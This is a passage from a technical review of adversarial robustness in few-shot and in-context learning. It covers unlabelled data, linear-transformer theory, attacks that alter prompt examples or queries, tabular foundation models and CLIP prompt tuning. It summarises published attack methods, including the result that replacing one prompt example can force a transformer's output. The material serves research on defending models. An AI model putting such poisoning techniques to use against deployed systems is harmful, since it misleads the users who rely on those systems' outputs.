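When the shared-distribution assumption fails, robustness learned on one set of images can largely disappear on another. The ImageNet extractor is 19 times as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST as on Intel Image. Almost no test image from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST met the second condition with this extractor, and accuracy fell steeply under attack. Nern and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference between ImageNet and these low-resolution images.

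The bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 extractor, the longest row of $W$ has length 4.4, so the bound allows an added loss of 8.6, about 12 times the measured 0.74. A penalty on large weights reduced the row length to 2.1 and the measured added loss to 0.46.

Low sensitivity is sufficient for robustness if the classes are far enough apart. It is not necessary, because a head may give no weight to the features that the attack changes.

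### Unlabelled images

Unlabelled images are much easier to collect than labelled ones, and in 2019 Carmon and colleagues showed that they can also improve robustness. The reason is easy to calculate in the Gaussian model. In the earlier setting, with no shared subspace and one labelled example, the robust error was 49%. The classifier from that one example is fragile, but it labels about 99% of clean inputs correctly, so the learner can use it to label 100 more inputs and average all of them.

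The few wrong labels shorten the average by about 2%, while the noise per coordinate falls from 4.83 to about 0.48. The robust error drops to practically zero. Without unlabelled inputs, it took five labelled examples to bring the error down to 0.6%.

Few-shot learners lack the accurate first classifier that this requires. R2-D2 trained with adversarial querying mislabels about 42% of clean query images on five-shot miniImageNet. The unlabelled images must also come from the new task's classes. The task's query images do, but the attacker may already have altered them, and training on them would then turn an inference-time attack into a poisoning attack.

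Unlabelled data can also improve the shared extractor before any new task arrives. In the linear model of Deng and colleagues, labels predicted by a first classifier are as good as true labels, up to constants, for finding the subspace. However, their theorem requires at least on the order of $m + d$ labelled examples in each training task. In their ImageNet experiment, adding the other 90% of the images, with labels from an ordinary network, raised the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 87.8%.

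For robust few-shot learning, the measured benefit is smaller. For the unlabelled photographs that Wang and colleagues added to MAML's meta-training, the fairest comparison is with the same TRADES penalty and no extra photographs:

| Test | Clean accuracy, without and with | Robust accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 39.06%, 37.10% | 23.56%, 25.51% |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 40.23%, 40.59% | 27.45%, 28.06% |
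| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 57.46%, 57.62% | 34.72%, 34.76% |

On miniImageNet, the extra photographs raised robust accuracy by two points at a budget of 2/255 and lowered clean accuracy by the same amount. The robust gain grew as Wang and colleagues increased the test budget towards 10/255. On CIFAR-FS, the effect was within the usual variation between runs, and with five shots it was almost zero. Xiao and colleagues gained about 7.5 points from extra images with ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, but they used more than two unlabelled images per labelled image, and the extra images showed the same classes as the test.

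## Do models that learn from examples in a prompt behave the same way?

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. This *in-context learning* is a form of meta-learning. Pretraining on many tasks is the outer loop, the examples in the prompt are the support set, and a single pass through the network takes the place of the inner loop. The query is the input to classify, which comes last in the prompt. Altering the query is therefore an inference-time attack, while altering the examples poisons the support set.

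### How a single pass can learn

Most of the theory concerns *linear transformers*, which leave out the nonlinear part of the attention mechanism. With suitable weights, one such layer turns $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $z$ into the output

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot z)$$

This is a linear classifier whose weight vector is the average of $y_i x_i$, the rule that Schmidt and colleagues analysed. A gradient descent step of size 1 from $w = 0$ gives the same weight vector, because the squared loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ has the gradient $-\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$ there. So one layer can do what MAML's inner loop does for a linear model that starts from zero.

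### One altered example can set the answer

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study attacks that change the examples in the prompt but not the query. Each task is a regression problem with labels $y = w \cdot x$, where the weights and inputs are normally distributed. They prove that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer return any chosen number by replacing any single example. The replacement can pair an ordinary-looking input with a suitable label, or an ordinary-looking label with a suitable input. The theorem assumes unlimited pretraining tasks and training by infinitely small gradient steps from a particular starting point.

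The averaging rule shows why this works. Changing the label $y_i$ by $\Delta$ changes the output by $\Delta\,(x_i \cdot z)/n$, so some $\Delta$ produces the desired output unless $x_i \cdot z$ is zero. But the required change can be large. With 40 examples and 20 features, a typical label has a size of about 4.5, and moving the output by that much typically requires changing one label by about 40. A simple check for outliers would catch a change that large.

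Anwar and colleagues also used gradient methods to attack eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers. Replacing the input of one example was enough to bring the output close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels usually had to alter several examples. Deeper models were not consistently more robust. Longer prompts improved robustness when the number of altered examples stayed fixed, but not when the proportion of altered examples stayed fixed.

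Adversarial training worked well, even when it came only after ordinary pretraining and took a fifth as many steps. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. Clean accuracy fell moderately with training against altered labels and very slightly with training against altered inputs. These results are encouraging, though the tasks were all simple linear regressions.

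### Robust pretraining with one layer

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, study attacks on the query. Their pretraining resembles adversarial querying in that the examples in the prompt stay clean, while the attacker can shift each feature of the query by up to $\epsilon$. They train a one-layer linear transformer on $d$ artificial tasks with $d$ features each. In each task, a different feature equals the label, while the others have the label's sign but an average size of only $\lambda/2$.

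For several values of $\epsilon$, they find the best weights exactly, with every weight limited to between 0 and 1. Multiplying out these weights shows which classifier the transformer applies to the query. After ordinary pretraining, every feature counts equally. After adversarial pretraining, each feature counts roughly in proportion to $\mu_i$, the average of $y x_i$ over the examples, so the strong feature dominates. The attack makes the average margin negative when $\epsilon$ exceeds, respectively,

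$$\frac{\sum_i \mu_i}{d} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i \mu_i^2}{\sum_i \mu_i}$$

With 100 features and $\lambda = 0.1$, these limits are about 0.06 and 0.21.

The theorem for new tasks allows many strong, weak and useless features, provided that few of the informative ones tend to offset the others. If strong features have an average size of 160/255 and weak ones 8/255, an attack of size 8/255 defeats the ordinary model once there are about 20 weak features for every strong one. The robust model resists the attack until there are about 400, ignoring constants. However, if the attack budget in pretraining is large enough, the best weights are all zero and the model gives no answer.

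The comparison may make ordinary pretraining look worse than it is. The ordinary model weights all features equally, so it ignores the examples when it chooses a label. It can still classify clean queries because every informative feature already points toward the label. For real images, Kumano and colleagues ensure this beforehand by flipping the sign of pixels that point the other way, so part of the learning takes place outside the transformer.

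They tested both models on pairs of classes from three image data sets, with clean accuracy before the stroke and robust accuracy after it:

| Data set | Budget $\epsilon$ | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |

The ordinary models fail almost as badly as the ordinary meta-learners did. Robust pretraining helps a lot on digits and clothing, but on CIFAR-10 the model's accuracy stays well below the 50% it would get by always choosing the same class. The attack budget there is about three times the usual 8/255, so this is a harsh test for photographs.

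Clean accuracy falls by one to four points. Kumano and colleagues explain this loss much as Tsipras and colleagues did: the robust model follows a strong feature that is right only with probability $p$, while the ordinary model also uses weak features, which are always right in this task. According to an informal version of another theorem, when the number of examples $n$ is small and $p$ is close to one half, the ordinary model answers clean queries correctly with probability at least $1 - e^{-n}$, and the robust model with probability at most $1 - 1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, the robust model's accuracy with 25 examples would be at most 80%.

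### What deeper models can reach

These theorems bound the average margin, which does not determine robust accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) bounds the error itself for linear transformers with several layers. All tasks share one class mean $\mu$ and one noise covariance $\Sigma$, but each task applies its own random rotation to the inputs. The attacker can move the query by a Euclidean distance $\rho$ smaller than the length of $\mu$.

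Before the rotation, the most robust classifier for such a task has the weight vector

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \; \tau\,\|(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu\| = \rho$$

Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero and the classifier relies heavily on features with little noise, however faint they are. A larger $\tau$ reduces this reliance. For example, suppose that one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, another has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and $\rho = 0.5$. The formula then gives $\tau \approx 0.68$ and these error rates:

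| Classifier | Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean queries | 1 and 30 | 0.08% | 94% |
| Most robust | 0.60 and 0.44 | 11% | 27% |

Kumano proves that a transformer can learn the robust rule from adversarial pretraining and then apply it to new tasks using only clean examples. This holds if the transformer has at least as many layers as there are different noise levels among the directions that carry signal. With $m$ pretraining tasks and $n$ examples per task, the robust error exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m + 1/n$. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed excess in robust error, even with unlimited tasks and examples, whenever those directions have at least two different noise levels. Under the same condition, robust pretraining lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, as in the example.

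The new tasks are rotations of a single problem, so pretraining can learn one level of discounting for faint features that works for all of them. If tasks differed in their means or noise, no single value of $\tau$ would suit them all, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### More examples can make an ordinary model more fragile

Kumano also trained ten-layer linear transformers on 1,000 artificial tasks with 100 features. Each row of the table uses the same number of examples in pretraining and testing, with clean accuracy before the stroke:

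| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 52.8% | 92.4% / 75.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

With more examples, the ordinary model's clean accuracy rises and its robust accuracy falls, probably because it learns to use faint features more precisely, and those are the features that the attacker can reverse. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the model's robust accuracy varies between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 21 points.

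After adversarial pretraining, more examples raise both accuracies. Kumano proves that robust prediction can need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples where clean prediction needs one, in line with Schmidt and colleagues' result for a single task. The averaging rule shows where $\sqrt d$ comes from. Suppose that the class mean has length $\sqrt d$ and that the noise in each coordinate is about 1. The average of $n$ examples then misses the mean by a distance of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. This tilts the classifier and lowers its average margin, for a weight vector of length 1, by about

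$$\sqrt d \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac{d/n}{d} = \frac{\sqrt d}{2n}$$

On clean inputs the full margin is about $\sqrt d$, so the loss hardly matters. But if the attacker can remove all but a constant part of the margin, the loss must stay below that constant, which requires $n$ of order $\sqrt d$. The theorem assumes an attack this strong. A weaker attack would leave more of the margin and so require fewer examples.

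For a test on photographs, Kumano trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to distinguish two classes from 50 examples of each. The test classes did not appear in pretraining.

| Data set | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Clean accuracy falls by 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3 on Caltech-256. Under attack on Tiny ImageNet, the robust model scores only slightly above the 50% that a constant answer would get.

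The attacks changed 512 summary features of each image rather than its pixels, with a total change of length up to 2.26. These features come from principal component analysis, which never lengthens a change. The test therefore also covers every change up to that length in the 64 by 64 pixel image, which includes shifting every colour value by 5/255 but not by 8/255.

### Does a stability bound apply?

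None of these theorems uses algorithmic stability. Kumano instead shows that the robust loss on $m$ pretraining tasks is close to the expected robust loss, uniformly over all transformers with bounded weights. The rate of $1/\sqrt m + 1/n$ matches the order of Maurer's stability bound, although Maurer bounds the generalization gap and Kumano bounds the distance from the best possible classifier. The hidden constant can depend on the number of features and layers, so the theorem does not give a usable numerical bound for a particular model.

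For the one-layer averaging rule, half of a stability bound is easy to derive. If labels are $+1$ or $-1$ and inputs have length at most $R$, replacing one example moves the weight vector by at most $2R/n$. An attacker who can move the query by a distance $\rho$ produces a query of length at most $R + \rho$, so the robust margin changes by at most

$$\frac{2R(R + \rho)}{n}$$

If the loss changes no faster than the margin, this is also a cap on $\beta$, the stability of adaptation. It has no extra term for kinks in the robust loss, because the rule does not take gradient steps on that loss. The cap depends on the limit on the data, because without a limit on the labels, no finite cap exists. The attack of Anwar and colleagues exploits this.

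Half of the stability argument is still missing, namely a limit on how much one pretraining task can change the transformer. The arguments for proximal meta-learning don't provide this limit because they need a convex loss. The transformer layer multiplies its weight matrices together, which makes the pretraining loss non-convex in those matrices.

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) bounds a different worst case, in which an adversary shifts the distribution of tasks instead of altering a query. In this bound, the number of extra examples grows with the square of the shift. The proof relies on a lemma that one linear layer computes ridge regression exactly. The lemma can't be right in general, because the layer's output is a polynomial in the examples, while ridge regression requires inverting a matrix that depends on them.

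### Tabular models under attack

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers pretrained on artificial tables. They classify the rows of a new table using labelled rows as the prompt. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both models with a budget of 0.5. The prompts held up to 10,000 labelled rows, far more than in few-shot learning. The data sets contain loan applications (LCLD), web addresses that may be phishing sites (URL) and intensive-care patients (WIDS). The strongest attack in the paper combines gradient steps with an evolutionary search and satisfies rules that link the columns.

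They also tried two defences, both with attacks of up to 0.3. One fine-tunes the model's weights on attacked queries. The other leaves the weights alone and gradually replaces the labelled rows in the prompt with attacked copies. The table shows the share of positive cases that each model recognises, without an attack and under the strongest one:

| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
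| TabPFNv2, none | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuned weights | 62.7% / 12.0% | 97.2% / 31.2% | 73.3% / 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, attacked rows in prompt | 60.4% / 41.2% | 96.2% / 69.4% | 70.7% / 51.5% |
| TabICL, none | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |
| TabICL, fine-tuned weights | 54.4% / 20.4% | 96.6% / 22.6% | 71.6% / 32.2% |
| TabICL, attacked rows in prompt | 60.3% / 39.6% | 97.3% / 75.6% | 76.2% / 54.7% |

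Without a defence, the damage is severe but less complete than for few-shot image classifiers. The true figures may be lower, because doubling the search from 100 to 200 rounds reduced them further on URL and WIDS. Testing with gradient steps alone would have greatly understated the damage, since they left TabICL with 82.9% on URL, while the combined attack left it with 20.2%.

In-context learning isn't the only approach that is fragile in these tests. Under attack, the accuracy of boosted decision trees fell to 10.3%, 16.3% and 35.7% on the three data sets. The most robust undefended model was STG, a neural network trained separately for each data set, whose accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 63.6%.

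Increasing the number of labelled rows in the prompt from 1,000 to 10,000 mostly changed robustness little, and for TabPFNv2 on loan applications, robustness fell sharply. This suggests that a longer prompt may not be able to replace robust training.

Putting attacked rows in the prompt works much better than fine-tuning. The reverse was true of MAML, where attacking queries during meta-training helped and including attacked support images barely did. But the two settings differ greatly, since a prompt of thousands of rows can show the model many more disguised cases with their correct labels than 25 images can. The fine-tuning was also brief, with at most 20 passes at a very low learning rate, so it is weak evidence of what adversarial pretraining would achieve. The prompt defence also requires new attacks for every new table, which robust pretraining is supposed to avoid.

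This defence only slightly reduces accuracy on unattacked data. On WIDS, TabICL's overall accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.5%, although it recognised slightly more positive cases. The attack results leave out negative cases, so a model could improve its score by predicting "positive" more often.

An attacker does less damage without the exact prompt. Attacks on TabPFNv2 that used other rows from the same source lowered its score on LCLD to 32.6%, compared with 9.2% for attacks that used the exact prompt. However, keeping the prompt secret offers little protection, because attacks designed for an unrelated neural network lowered the score to 9.9%.

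### Vision-language models that train on a few attacked images

CLIP and similar models label an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes such a model more robust by learning the text side from a few attacked images. The training objective keeps the match between image and text consistent under attack, while favoring distinct features for clean and attacked images. The "prompts" in this paper are input sequences learned by training, so the method is closer to fitting a new last layer in R2-D2 than to in-context learning.

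Zhou and colleagues report that training on 1% of the data matches the best earlier robustness on tasks for which the model has seen no examples. Large-scale pretraining may therefore reduce the data needed for robust tuning. The tuning is still necessary, because few-shot CLIP models without a defence collapse under attack. Even defended models still improve with more images per class.
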